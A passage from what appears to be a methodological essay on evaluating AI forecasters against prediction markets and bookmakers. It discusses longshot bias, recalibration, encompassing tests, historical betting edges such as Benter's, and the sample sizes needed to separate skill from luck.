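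Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, tested this with 19,770 picks that 285 people made in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 season. Favourites attracted 60.6% of the picks, and favourites playing away attracted 68.2%. Picks on those away favourites won only 47.8% of the time. Levitt concluded that bookmakers know that bettors overrate favourites and deliberately set spreads slightly too high. If a fraction *f* of the money is on the favourite, which covers the spread with probability *p*, the bookmaker's expected profit per unit bet is

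2.1 × (*f* + *p* − 2*pf*) − 1.

The bookmaker's expected profit is 5% when the money is evenly split or each side is equally likely to cover. It rises to 6.1% when 63% of the money is on a favourite that covers 48% of the time. On Levitt's figures, shading the line raised profits by 23% over balancing the bets. His data are contest picks rather than separate cash bets, but Paul and Weinbach (2011), in *NFL bettor biases and price setting*, found the same behaviour in data on dollars bet with a real bookmaker.

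Bookmakers can't shade the line much further without losing money to bettors who take the other side. From 1980 to 2001, away favourites covered the spread 46.7% of the time, so bets on their opponents won 53.3% of the time and returned a profit of almost 2%. That win rate is less than a percentage point above break-even, and the difference may be luck. Still, an AI that tended to pick home underdogs would have had a winning record over those two decades without knowing anything about football. The bias wouldn't show up in the price either, because nearly every spread bet costs the same.

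### Prices on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading. They recorded the last price and, where they could, the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. People who bought at under ten cents lost over 60%, and those who bought above 50 cents made a small gain. These percentages exaggerate the pricing error, because a five-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% before fees even though its price is off by only two cents.

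A regression gives a better idea of the size of the error. For contracts that pay if the event happens ("yes" contracts), Bürgi and colleagues estimated

average outcome − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price,

with everything in cents. On this line, contracts at 5 cents win about 3.4% of the time and those at 95 cents about 96.5%.

Traders who accepted a standing offer lost an average of 31% per contract after fees, while those who posted the offers lost 10%. These averages weight a two-cent contract and a 90-cent one equally. Traders who posted offers and bought at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33% per contract. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that average beliefs lie about 9% of the way from the true chance to 50%. Disagreement of the kind Ali described alone did not reproduce it, because it would have made cheap contracts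 profitable for the people posting offers.

The bias varied by year and subject. The coefficient on price was 0.048 in 2024 and 0.021 in the first months of 2025. It was 0.058 for cryptocurrency questions, but about 0.02 and not clearly different from zero for politics and entertainment. The bias persisted in the busiest fifth of markets, where the coefficient was 0.032, compared with 0.045 in the quietest fifth. On the fitted line for entertainment, "yes" contracts were too expensive at every price, by 2.6 cents at 10 cents and 1.0 cent at 90 cents. A forecaster who lowered the price of every such contract would have improved on the market without following entertainment news.

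In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, Jon Becker analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades up to 2025 and found that five-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time. That is a smaller error than the regression implies, although buyers of "yes" at one cent still had an expected loss of 41%. The basketball prices that Angelini and De Angelis studied had almost no bias. In *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan expects the biases to decline, which would leave less to exploit.

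Fees can also make accurate prices look biased. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* models a trading fee that is equal on both sides. In the model, the price stays at the true probability, but returns after fees still follow a form of the longshot pattern. A chart of returns is therefore weaker evidence of mispricing than a comparison of prices with outcomes.

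### What shading is worth

Suppose an AI sees a Kalshi price of 5 cents and answers 3.4% because it has learned that longshots win less often than their prices imply. If the regression line is right, the AI's expected Brier score is better than the market's by 0.00025, and its expected log score by 0.003. Correcting a bias of this size can't explain an average Brier advantage of 0.01 over thousands of questions.

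Yet the AI comes closer to the outcome than the price does on about 97% of these questions, namely the ones that resolve "no". It would still come closer on 95% of them if the price were exactly right. When many of the questions are longshots, the share on which a forecaster beat the market is therefore almost useless as evidence.

Small samples can also inflate the Brier gain. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared raw Polymarket prices with the forecasts of professional superforecasters on 25 central-bank meetings, each with three possible decisions. The superforecasters scored better on 76% of days, and their average daily Brier score was 0.135, against Polymarket's 0.159. Karvetski is a data scientist at Good Judgment, which runs the superforecaster panel.

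If the market on a given day gives 80% to the decision the bank eventually makes and 20% to one alternative, its Brier score, summed over the outcomes, is 0.08. Moving those prices to 85% and 15% lowers the score to 0.045, which is a larger improvement than the entire difference Karvetski found. If the bank nearly always made the expected decision, a rule that pushed every price away from 50% could have matched the superforecasters. The superforecasters may well have had real insight, but showing it requires comparing their forecasts with adjusted prices.

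### How removing the margin can create an edge

With bookmakers' odds, the researcher's own arithmetic can produce a longshot bias. Shin's method, an alternative to proportional rescaling, assumes that a fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders. If *r* is an outcome's inverse odds and *R* is the sum over all outcomes, its probability is

[√(*z*² + 4(1 − *z*)*r*²/*R*) − *z*] ÷ [2(1 − *z*)],

with *z* chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. When there are only two outcomes, this amounts to subtracting half the overround from each. Here are both methods for a one-sided tennis match with an overround of 5.2%:

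| | Favourite | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal odds | 1.10 | 7.00 |
| Inverse odds | 0.909 | 0.143 |
| Proportional probability | 0.864 | 0.136 |
| Shin probability | 0.883 | 0.117 |

Suppose that outsiders at these odds win 11.7% of the time and an AI forecasts 12.5%. The AI's expected score gap is +0.0003 against the proportional figure, so it beats the bookmaker, but −0.0001 against Shin's figure, so it loses. If outsiders actually won 13.6% of the time, Shin's method would instead give the AI an undeserved advantage.

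For two outcomes, the methods differ by the overround multiplied by the distance between the proportional probability and 50%. Doubling the overround roughly doubles this difference and quadruples its effect on the Brier score. The choice of method matters most for lopsided contests at bookmakers with a high overround, and hardly matters for even contests.

A simulated bet shows the error more clearly. If an evaluation lets the AI back the favourite at the "fair" price of 0.864 when its true chance is 0.883, the bet appears to earn 2.2%. At the bookmaker's actual odds of 1.10, it loses 2.9%.

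### Recalibrating the price

A simple safeguard is to correct the price before comparing anything with it. The usual formula works with the logit of a probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit towards certainty:

logit(outcome probability) = *a* + *b* × logit(price).

The researcher estimates *a* and *b* by logistic regression on earlier questions from the same market, then applies them unchanged to the test questions to get the recalibrated prices. A *b* above 1 pushes prices away from 50%, which corrects a favourite-longshot bias, while a *b* below 1 pulls prices that are too extreme back towards 50%. A negative *a* lowers every "yes" price, which would correct the bias in Kalshi's entertainment markets.

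With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.13, a price of 5 cents becomes 3.5% and one of 95 cents becomes 96.5%, close to the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted. The same values turn 20 cents into 17.3%, where their line gives 18.9%, so the fit needs checking in the middle as well as at the ends. Because the bias varied so much between subjects and years, it is better to estimate *a* and *b* separately for each subject where there are enough past questions. For bookmakers' odds, the fit also removes most of the difference between proportional and Shin probabilities.

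The researcher then compares the AI's score with the recalibrated price's score. If the AI had only lowered the market's probabilities for longshots by the right amount, the two scores would be about equal.

### A mechanical bettor

Trading records need a different comparison, because stakes and costs affect profit and because some biases don't appear in the price. The natural benchmark is a mechanical bettor, which follows a fixed rule to exploit a known bias on the same markets, at the same times and with the same fees. On Kalshi the rule might be to buy "no" on every contract priced under ten cents, and in American football to back every home underdog. The mechanical bettor should also use the same type of order as the AI. An AI that waits for others to accept its offers and mostly buys favourites could earn 2% on Kalshi and still do worse than the 2.6% average for traders who did the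 same.

A researcher can make a closer comparison by matching each trade individually. For each contract the AI bought, the researcher randomly draws others with the same price, subject and time to closing, and calculates the profit from buying the same side. Repeating the draw many times shows the range of profits someone could have earned just by favoring the same kinds of bet as the AI. Only profit above that range suggests that the AI knew which particular contracts to choose.

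### Testing for added information

Researchers often look for added information by finding the average of forecast and price that best fits the outcomes. The developers of the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, reported weights of this kind. If *q* is the raw price, *p* the forecast and *y* the outcome, the best-fitting weight on the forecast under squared error is

*w* = Σ(*y* − *q*)(*p* − *q*) ÷ Σ(*p* − *q*)².

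However, *w* can be large even when the forecast adds no information to the price. If a market's prices are overconfident, so that the true chance is only 80% as far from one half as the price, events priced at 90% happen 82% of the time. A forecaster who copies the price but moves it 40% of the way to one half would say 74%. The formula gives this copy a weight of 50%, because averaging it with the price produces exactly 82%. Someone who answered 50% to every question would receive a weight of 20%.

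Thin markets are likely to be overconfident in this way, because random errors push some prices too high and others too low. In a market with the usual longshot bias, a forecast that copies the price but moves it too far toward 0% or 100% gets the undeserved weight instead.

The remedy is to put the recalibrated price in the encompassing test:

logit(outcome probability) = α + β × logit(recalibrated price) + γ × logit(forecast).

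If the recalibration is right, neither the cautious copy nor the constant 50% can improve the fit. If γ differs from zero by more than chance allows, the forecast contains information that the corrected price lacks. The equation's own α and β can also correct for some remaining bias in the test data, but biases that vary by subject or by team need separate terms.

The coefficient is hard to estimate when an AI's forecasts closely follow the market. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, ranked language models by this kind of coefficient on random halves of the same question set. The two rankings correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, recommends measuring how much the average log score improves when the forecast is added to a regression that already includes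 the price.

That improvement also needs correcting, because adding a useless forecast to a regression on *N* questions raises the average log score on those same questions by about 1/(2*N*), or 0.01 for 50 questions. After this correction, Vaticinus found that leading models added about 0.001 across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, between 2024 and 2026. For a Kalshi contract priced at 5 cents, lowering the forecast to correct for longshot bias would gain three times as much over the raw price. Human superforecasters added about 0.09, so the test can detect a contribution, though this figure comes from a single round with 23 people and 56 questions. The benchmark's "market" prices include prices from play-money markets and forecasts from a site without trading, which should have been easier to improve on than prices from a busy exchange.

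### Whether the source of the accuracy matters

If the AI scores better than the price, its answer is the better one to use for someone who only needs a probability for tomorrow's Kalshi question, wherever the improvement comes from. But if the AI is only correcting a known pricing bias, a two-parameter formula would give the same improvement with very little computation, and the improvement would vanish once traders corrected the bias.

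The source of the AI's advantage matters when people use its record against Kalshi as a reason to trust it on questions that have no market. A company estimating whether a project will finish on time has no market price for the AI to adjust. If the AI beat Kalshi only by adjusting prices, its record is no evidence of how well it would answer the company's question.

An AI that corrects for a common human error, such as overestimating the chance of unlikely events, may give better advice than a person who makes it. How to interpret the AI's score depends on whether it saw the market price. If it did as well as the recalibrated price without seeing the market price, it would have no edge over that benchmark, but it would have separated likely events from unlikely ones about as well as the market did, using only its own research. An AI that saw the price could get the same score by copying and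 adjusting it. Vaticinus found that the same models scored better when the market's probability was in the prompt, so forecasts made without it are the better guide to what an AI can do on its own.

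## People and statistical models that did beat the odds

William Benter, an American gambler, won money on Hong Kong horse races for years with a computer model that estimated each horse's chances without using the odds. He combined the model's estimates with the odds before betting. His is the clearest published case of a bettor who had information that the odds did not reflect. A later success in football came from exploiting individual bookmakers' errors, and one in basketball was only simulated.

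### Benter's horse-racing model

Benter started from an article he found in a university library in Las Vegas, Bolton and Chapman's *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (1986). Its method, the multinomial logit, gives each horse a score *v*, a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race. The horse's chance of winning is then

*p*ᵢ = e^(*v*ᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(*v*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the runners, so the chances in each race add up to 1. Bolton and Chapman estimated the weights from 200 races. In tests on races left out of the fitting, small bets that avoided longshots seemed to promise a profit, but so few races could hardly establish one.

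Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a chapter that first appeared in 1994, adds a second step. If *f* is the model's probability for a horse and π is the probability implied by the public's bets, the combined probability is

*c*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ^α πᵢ^β ÷ Σ *f*ⱼ^α πⱼ^β.

Past results determine α and β. These results should come from races not used to fit the model, because a model looks more accurate than it is on the races it was fitted to and would get too much weight.

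Benter needed the odds because the public knew things his model left out, such as how a horse had looked in training. Suppose the model gives a horse a 20% chance of winning and the public gives it 10%. The horse may be underpriced, or the public may know about a weakness that isn't in the model. A bettor who backs every horse that the model rates higher than the public does will bet on many of the model's worst overestimates.

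If α and β are both 0.5, and the model's other estimates are all lower than the public's in the same proportion, the combined probability is 14.3%. If the track keeps 17% of the pool, a winning $1 ticket pays $8.30. The expected profit on this bet is 66% using the model's estimate alone and 19% using the combined estimate. A bettor following Kelly's rule would stake 9% of the bankroll on the first estimate but only 2.5% on the second. If the horse's true chance is 12%, the bet loses slightly on average, and the bettor who trusted the model alone has staked more than three times as much.

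Benter measured the model's value by how much adding it to the odds improved the fit. The measure of fit, a pseudo-R², is 0 for a forecaster who gives every runner the same chance and 1 for one who is always certain and right. It was about 0.12 for the odds alone and about 0.14 for the odds and model combined. In a race with twelve runners, that difference is roughly 0.05 in log score, a large gain for a bettor who places hundreds of bets a year.

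Some of this gain could have come from correcting a favourite-longshot bias, but the studies mentioned earlier found no such bias in Hong Kong, so most of the gain probably came from the model. Benter's second step is an early form of the encompassing test, and the model passed it.

Benter also reports that his model made significant profits over five years of real betting, after the track's take. This is his own account, but Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* puts his eventual winnings at close to a billion dollars.

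As Grady and colleagues describe, Benter bet only a fraction of the amount that Kelly's rule prescribes, to allow for errors in his probabilities, and he limited his bets further because they moved the odds against him. In the example above, suppose the pool holds $1 million, of which $100,000 is on the horse, and the combined estimate is right. The first dollar staked has an expected profit of 19 cents. The best total stake is about $10,000, with an expected profit of about $890, and at $21,000 the expected profit is zero.

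His edge attracted competition. Former colleagues set up their own operations, and other gamblers used his chapter as a manual. The odds boards at the Hong Kong tracks began to highlight large swings in the betting, so ordinary bettors could see which horses the computer syndicates were backing. All of this moved the odds towards the models' estimates, gradually leaving less for any one model to add.

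### Betting against the outlying bookmaker

In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner first checked how accurate the bookmakers' average odds were, using 479,440 matches in 818 leagues from 2005 to 2015 and odds from up to 32 firms. When they grouped outcomes by the inverse of the average odds, the actual frequencies lay almost exactly on a straight line with a slope near 1. The line was 3.4 percentage points too low for home wins and 3.7 for away wins, roughly the effect of the bookmakers' margin.

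They then looked for single firms that were out of line. The rule was to bet $50 whenever the best odds on offer exceeded

1 ÷ (1/average odds − 0.05).

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the rule requires odds above 2.22. The true chance is about 0.50 − 0.034, or 46.6%, so a bet at 2.22 has an expected profit of 3.6%.

| Test | Bets | Return | Random bets at the best odds |
|---|---|---|---|
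| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | +3.5% | −3.3% |
| Odds 1 to 5 hours before the match, 2015–16 | 6,994 | +9.9% | +0.2% |
| Bets on paper, 2016 | 407 | +5.5% | – |
| Bets with money, 2016 | 265 | +8.5% | – |

The first result is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1 on past data. The other tests used new matches. For the bets on paper, an operator checked whether the bookmaker still offered the odds shown on the researchers' screen, and about 30% had already changed. The simulation still made a profit when the researchers removed a random 30% of its bets, but odds that change quickly are unlikely to be a random selection.

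The real-money bets are weak evidence. At these odds, luck alone gives the average return on 265 bets a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a return of 8.5% is not much more than one standard error above zero. Even when the paper bets are included, Kaunitz and colleagues calculate that random betting would have done as well about one time in eleven (p = 0.089). The case for the strategy therefore depends mainly on the simulations.

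In those simulations, random bets placed at the best available price lost only 3.3% at closing odds and roughly broke even in the hours before the match. An evaluation that lets an AI take the best of 32 prices therefore removes most or all of the bookmaker's margin, even if the AI has no forecasting skill.

The strategy showed that some bookmakers were slow or careless by using the average of the others' odds as a benchmark, which required no judgment about football. An AI that bought a contract on Kalshi because the same contract cost more on Polymarket would be doing much the same thing. It might make money, but it would have beaten one price by relying on another, so its profit would be no evidence that it could improve on the two combined.

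In the ten-year simulation, the adjusted consensus implied that 45.9% of the chosen bets would win, and 44.4% did. Kaunitz and colleagues treat this as a close match, but over 56,435 bets the difference is about seven standard errors. One explanation is that bookmakers offering unusually long odds sometimes had a good reason. In the six-month simulation, however, the chosen bets won slightly more often than expected.

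Errors in the records are another danger for any strategy that looks for unusual odds. In one published backtest of tennis betting, a single bet at wrongly recorded odds had a large effect on the profit. Without the error, the strategy no longer made money under practical conditions.

### A basketball model that was never tried with money

*Exploiting sports-betting market using machine learning* (Hubáček, Šourek and Železný, 2019) reported steady profits on professional basketball from a neural network trained to disagree with the bookmaker. The journal printed an erratum to the article in 2021, so the later and fuller figures in Hubáček's doctoral thesis, *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization* (2024), are better to use. They cover the same games as the results given earlier.

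Hubáček tried two networks, one using player statistics and the other team statistics. Each ran with and without the odds as an input, and with six different rewards for disagreement, for a total of 24 versions. Seventeen of them made money with stakes that balanced expected profit against risk, but all 24 lost money with equal stakes.

The strategy staked 602 units in all, one on each round of about 15 games. The best result, the 1.7% return given earlier, was a profit of about ten units over nine seasons. In Hubáček's simulated games, the return on a round had a variance of about 0.1. If real rounds varied as much, luck would shift the average over 602 rounds by about 1.3 percentage points, so a strategy with a true return of zero could easily have produced the best result.

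Returns also depended heavily on which games the strategy left out. Excluding games in which the player-based network estimated the home team's chance of winning at between 30% and 70% raised the return from 1.7% to 3.2%. Widening the excluded range to 20% to 80% lowered it to −5.4%. That last figure is noisier because it is based on fewer bets, but a bettor choosing a cut-off in advance would not have known which result to expect.

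If the profit were real, it would be hard to explain by a known bias. Hubáček and his co-author looked for a longshot bias in the odds and found none large enough to exploit. But there is also little sign that the models had new information. Even networks given both the odds and the statistics picked at most 68.8% of winners, no better than backing the bookmakers' favourites, though an encompassing test on the same forecasts would be a better check. The profits assume bets at closing odds, after the bookmaker's margin, but no bookmaker had to accept those bets.

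### When the odds-setters caught up

A statistical model of English football came close to matching bookmakers' odds around 2000, then fell behind. *Odds-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) compared the model with published odds on 9,727 matches over five seasons, from 1998–99 to 2002–03. The model used many facts about each match. According to a summary by the academic Graham Kendall, these included whether a team was still in the FA Cup and how much the match mattered to each side, and the model drew on fifteen seasons of results.

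The model forecast better than the odds in the early seasons but worse by the end, and it did not outperform the bookmakers over the whole period. Forrest and colleagues point out that competition between bookmakers was growing at the time, which made inaccurate odds more expensive to offer. Updating the model as the seasons passed did not improve its forecasts.

The betting results look better for the model than the accuracy results do. Equal bets on every outcome lost about 12%, roughly the bookmakers' margin. Betting only on the outcome the model rated the best value in each match lost 0.2%. Luck would move the average over that many bets by perhaps two points, so the model's bets were clearly better than blind ones. But avoiding longshots might also have reduced the 12% loss, and Kendall's summary mentions no such comparison.

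The model therefore probably contained some information that the odds lacked, but only enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. The odds also contained information that the model lacked, since adding them to the model improved its forecasts. At a margin of 2.5%, like Pinnacle's in the basketball data, the same bets would have made a good profit if the odds had been no more accurate than in 1998, but the competition that lowers margins also makes odds more accurate.

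Odds on less popular bets may stay inaccurate for longer. In research announced by the University of Reading, James Reade, Carl Singleton and Leighton Vaughan Williams tested a standard model of goal scoring on two Premier League seasons. The bookmakers' odds on exact scores had a clear favourite-longshot bias, while their odds on match results generally did not. In encompassing regressions, the model's probabilities for exact scores were better than those implied by the odds. A fairer comparison would use odds recalibrated to correct the bias.

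### How restricted accounts limit the evidence

A few months after Kaunitz and colleagues began betting real money, bookmakers started to restrict their accounts. Some bets needed manual approval. The strategy called for $50 a bet, but one firm would accept no more than $1.25 and another no more than $10.45. The researchers gave up after five months.

Small stakes need not ruin the evidence, because a percentage return can be measured on one-dollar bets. Selective refusals do more damage, because a bookmaker may refuse a bet after noticing that its odds are wrong, which leaves the accepted bets worse than the full set the strategy chose. The record then understates the quality of the selections, though it correctly shows what a bettor could earn. An AI evaluation at a bookmaker should log every bet the system tried to place, including refused ones, with the odds at that moment.

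Account restrictions also keep live betting records short. If the true return was 3.5%, as in the long simulation, it would take about 4,300 bets for the average return to be two standard errors above zero. At the researchers' pace of 265 bets in five months, that would have taken nearly seven years. The absence of long, audited winning records at bookmakers is therefore weak evidence that nobody can beat them. A restricted account is also weak evidence of good judgment, since bookmakers restricted these researchers for comparing prices.

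Benter could build a long record because he bet into a pool. The track earns its percentage whoever wins, so it has less reason to turn away a successful customer. His own effect on the odds limited how much he could bet. Exchanges such as Kalshi also earn fees from both winners and losers, which makes them a better place than a bookmaker to test an AI over thousands of bets.

### Telling new information from a pricing fault

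All these researchers compared their methods with the price on hundreds or thousands of similar events and accounted for the margin or the track's take. They also described their methods precisely enough for others to apply. This let Kaunitz and colleagues run random bets on the same matches to see how much of the profit came from the best odds alone. There is much less to check when a language model gives its opinion on a few dozen unrelated questions, especially if its developers change the model or the prompt during the test.

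Only Benter's case combines an added-information test with years of profitable betting, so it best supports a claim of new information. The football model of Forrest and colleagues probably had some new information too, but not enough to make money. Kaunitz and colleagues exploited a pricing fault, and the basketball results are too uncertain to assign to either cause. Benter's success sets a modest standard for an AI, because his model only had to improve the public's odds by enough to cover the track's take. It did not have to replace the public's judgment, and he would have bet badly if he had relied on the model alone.

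## How rare real edges are and how many questions it takes to show one

Benter succeeded, but an unknown number of gamblers tried something similar and lost. How much to trust a good record, whether a person's or an AI's, depends on how many of those claiming an edge really have one, and on whether the record is long enough to separate skill from luck.

### How many claimants have an edge

In the best-known count, *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) studied 2,076 actively managed American stock funds between 1975 and 2006. They measured each fund's alpha, its return after costs beyond what its exposure to common risks would explain. Some funds with a true alpha of zero look good by luck, so the researchers estimated how many funds had a true alpha of zero and subtracted the lucky ones from the apparent winners.

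The estimate relies on p-values. A fund with zero alpha is equally likely to get any p-value between 0 and 1, while the p-values of truly good and truly bad funds cluster near 0. Nearly all funds with high p-values therefore have zero alpha. About 60% of zero-alpha funds should have p-values above 0.4, so if 45% of all funds do, about 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 75%, have zero alpha. If each of these has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, 3.75% of all funds would be lucky winners. In an example that Barras and colleagues modelled on their later data, only 2% of funds are skilled, so about two-thirds of those that pass the test are lucky.

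An estimated 75.4% of the funds had zero alpha over their lifetimes, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share with positive alpha had been 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds had positive alpha over their lifetimes, so some managers could pick stocks, but their investors gained nothing from it. The method probably undercounts skill. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found in simulations that it misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha.

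The most commonly quoted estimate for prediction markets is that 3% of traders are skilled. It comes from a working paper by Gómez-Cram and three co-authors on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post, they compared traders' profits with 10,000 simulations in which luck decided the results. They counted an account as skilled if it beat at least 95% of its simulations, and *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) gives the share of such accounts as 3.14%. Luck alone could put up to 5% of accounts past this threshold, so the share does not by itself prove that any of these traders were skilled.

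The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another. If they had all been lucky, about 5% would have. So at least two in five of them, or a little over 1% of all accounts, must have had some real advantage. Even that may be too high, because the researchers chose the second set of events at random, and someone who backed Donald Trump in dozens of markets before the 2024 election would have had winning bets in both sets.

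Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, instead checked whether accounts that did well on earlier questions also did well on later ones. They studied Polymarket contracts on wars and diplomacy that cover the same event with several deadlines, such as a US strike on Iran by the end of February, March or December. This let them split each trader's profit into what came from betting on whether the event would happen and what came from betting on when.

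| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Significant at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated share with real skill | 0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Selected on earlier questions, significant on later ones | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Other accounts, significant on later ones | 6.4% | 9.0% |

In predicting whether events would happen, as many accounts passed as would have passed by luck. Among accounts that had traded at least ten of these questions, the estimated share with skill was higher, at about 1.6% for predicting whether events would happen and 7–11% for predicting when.

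Large profits don't reliably identify these people. In the study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, only 12% of the biggest winners beat the simulated benchmark, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on other events. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues) reports modest persistence in monthly results but warns that it may come from how the sample was selected.

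Trading a lot doesn't identify them either. In Crane and Strumpf's Kalshi election data, the only group that made money overall was the 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades, who earned 1.5% of the amount they traded. But when Pew Research Center looked at Polymarket users with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, the typical one had lost about $140.

Some of the persistent winners earn the spread by quoting prices to others, and some probably exploit known biases, so one in a hundred is a reasonable starting guess for the share of claimants with real insight. Human traders may be a poor guide to AI systems, but the early AI record gives little reason for a much higher guess. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of 527 ForecastBench entries demonstrably beat the market price.

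### What one good result is worth

Suppose 10 of 1,000 claimants have an edge, and each claimant takes a test that detects a real edge 80% of the time (its power) and has a 5% false-positive rate. About eight of the 10 with an edge will pass, along with about 50 of the 990 without one. A claimant who passes therefore has only about a 14% chance of having an edge.

| Share of claimants with an edge | After one pass | After two independent passes |
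|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

A second test on new questions therefore does more to settle whether an edge is real than arguing about the starting guess. Small tests provide much weaker evidence. With 20% power, only two of the ten real edges pass, and a claimant who passes has a 4% chance of having a real edge.

These figures are somewhat harsh. Most claimants without an edge are less accurate than the market, so fewer than 5% of them would pass. A conventional two-sided test also splits its 5% between unusually good and unusually bad results, so only 2.5% of claimants who match the market would pass by doing unusually well. That raises the 14% to 24%.

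### Why near-certain questions flatter every forecaster

Fan and colleagues report that 74% of the yes-or-no markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved "no", so anyone who always answered "no" would have been right that often. Polymarket claims that its prices were on the correct side of 50% a month before resolution in 90.4% of markets, which looks less impressive compared with that 74%.

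Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. Fan and colleagues found the first news reports of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as strikes and ceasefires. One day before those reports, the market had rated only 56% of the events with an open contract as at least 50% likely. It had rated all 51 of the central-bank decisions used for comparison at least that likely. An AI that copied the market price would therefore have seemed much more accurate on interest rates than on geopolitical events.

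Brier scores also depend on which questions a forecaster answers. Suppose two forecasters both know the true chance of every event, so neither has better judgment. One answers 90 questions about events with a 3% chance and 10 about events with a 50% chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.051. The other answers 50 of each, for an expected score of 0.140. Because people choose which questions to answer, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardizes scores within each question before comparing forecasters.

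When comparing an AI with a market, the remedy is to use the average gap between their scores. A question on which both forecasts are 2% then adds nothing to the gap. Such near-certain questions are common. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A test on 3,000 questions may therefore contain only about 1,500 that help distinguish the AI from the market.

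### How many questions a test needs

As derived earlier, the score gap on one question is (*p* − *q*)(2*y* − *p* − *q*), where *p* is the AI's forecast, *q* the price and *y* the outcome. Only *y* is random. If the true chance is *t*, the gap has

mean = (*p* − *q*)(2*t* − *p* − *q*),

standard deviation = 2 |*p* − *q*| √(*t*(1 − *t*)).

When the AI is exactly right, *t* = *p* and the mean is (*p* − *q*)². For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the average gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so

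*n* = 2.80² × (standard deviation ÷ mean)².

If the price is 0.50 and the AI correctly says 0.55, the mean gain is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Because the standard deviation is twenty times the mean, the test needs about 3,100 questions.

| Price | Forecast and true chance | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 19,600 |
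| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 3,100 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.098 | 750 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.036 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 4,000 |

The last row is the correction for longshot bias on Kalshi described earlier.

On 100 questions like those in the second row, an AI that gave the correct probability every time would still have a 31% chance of scoring worse than the market. If the market's prices were correct instead, the AI would have a 31% chance of scoring better.

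These are best cases, because a real AI will be wrong in some of its disagreements with the price. Suppose it forecasts 0.60 when the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.56. The AI is still more accurate than the price, but its mean gain falls from 0.010 to 0.002, and the number of questions needed rises from 750 to about 19,000.

Some published sample sizes are much smaller. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) propose a design for testing AI agents against Polymarket. They calculate that 348 predictions are enough to detect an average gain of 0.02, and 1,392 a gain of 0.01, using a one-sided test and assuming that the AI typically differs from the price by 15 points. The arithmetic is correct, but a forecast of 0.65 against a price of 0.50 has an expected gain of 0.02 only if the true chance is 0.64, so the market would have to be 14 points wrong on a typical question.

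Showing that prices are wrong in the direction the AI indicates takes fewer questions than showing that the AI is more accurate. To test the first claim, a researcher can measure the profit from stakes of 2(*p* − *q*) at the quoted price, which averages zero if prices are right. In the five-point example, the mean profit is 0.005, twice the mean score gap, with the same standard deviation, so about 780 questions are enough, a quarter of the 3,100 needed to show greater accuracy.

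An evaluator can also estimate the noise before any question resolves. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that *t*(1 − *t*) is never more than a quarter. The standard error of the average gap is therefore at most the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two sets of forecasts, divided by √*n*. If the forecasts differ by 10 points in this sense over 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01, and a lead of less than 0.02 could easily be luck.

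In 2010 MacKay won his mathematics department's World Cup prediction tournament, finishing 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had been submitting the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a convincing lead over the 64 matches would have been about ten times larger, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

### When questions share an outcome

All these sample sizes assume independent questions. On February 28, 2026, a single US strike on Iran settled 18 Polymarket contracts. An AI that gave war a higher probability than the market did would have beaten the market on all 18 because of one judgment.

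If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of *r*, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

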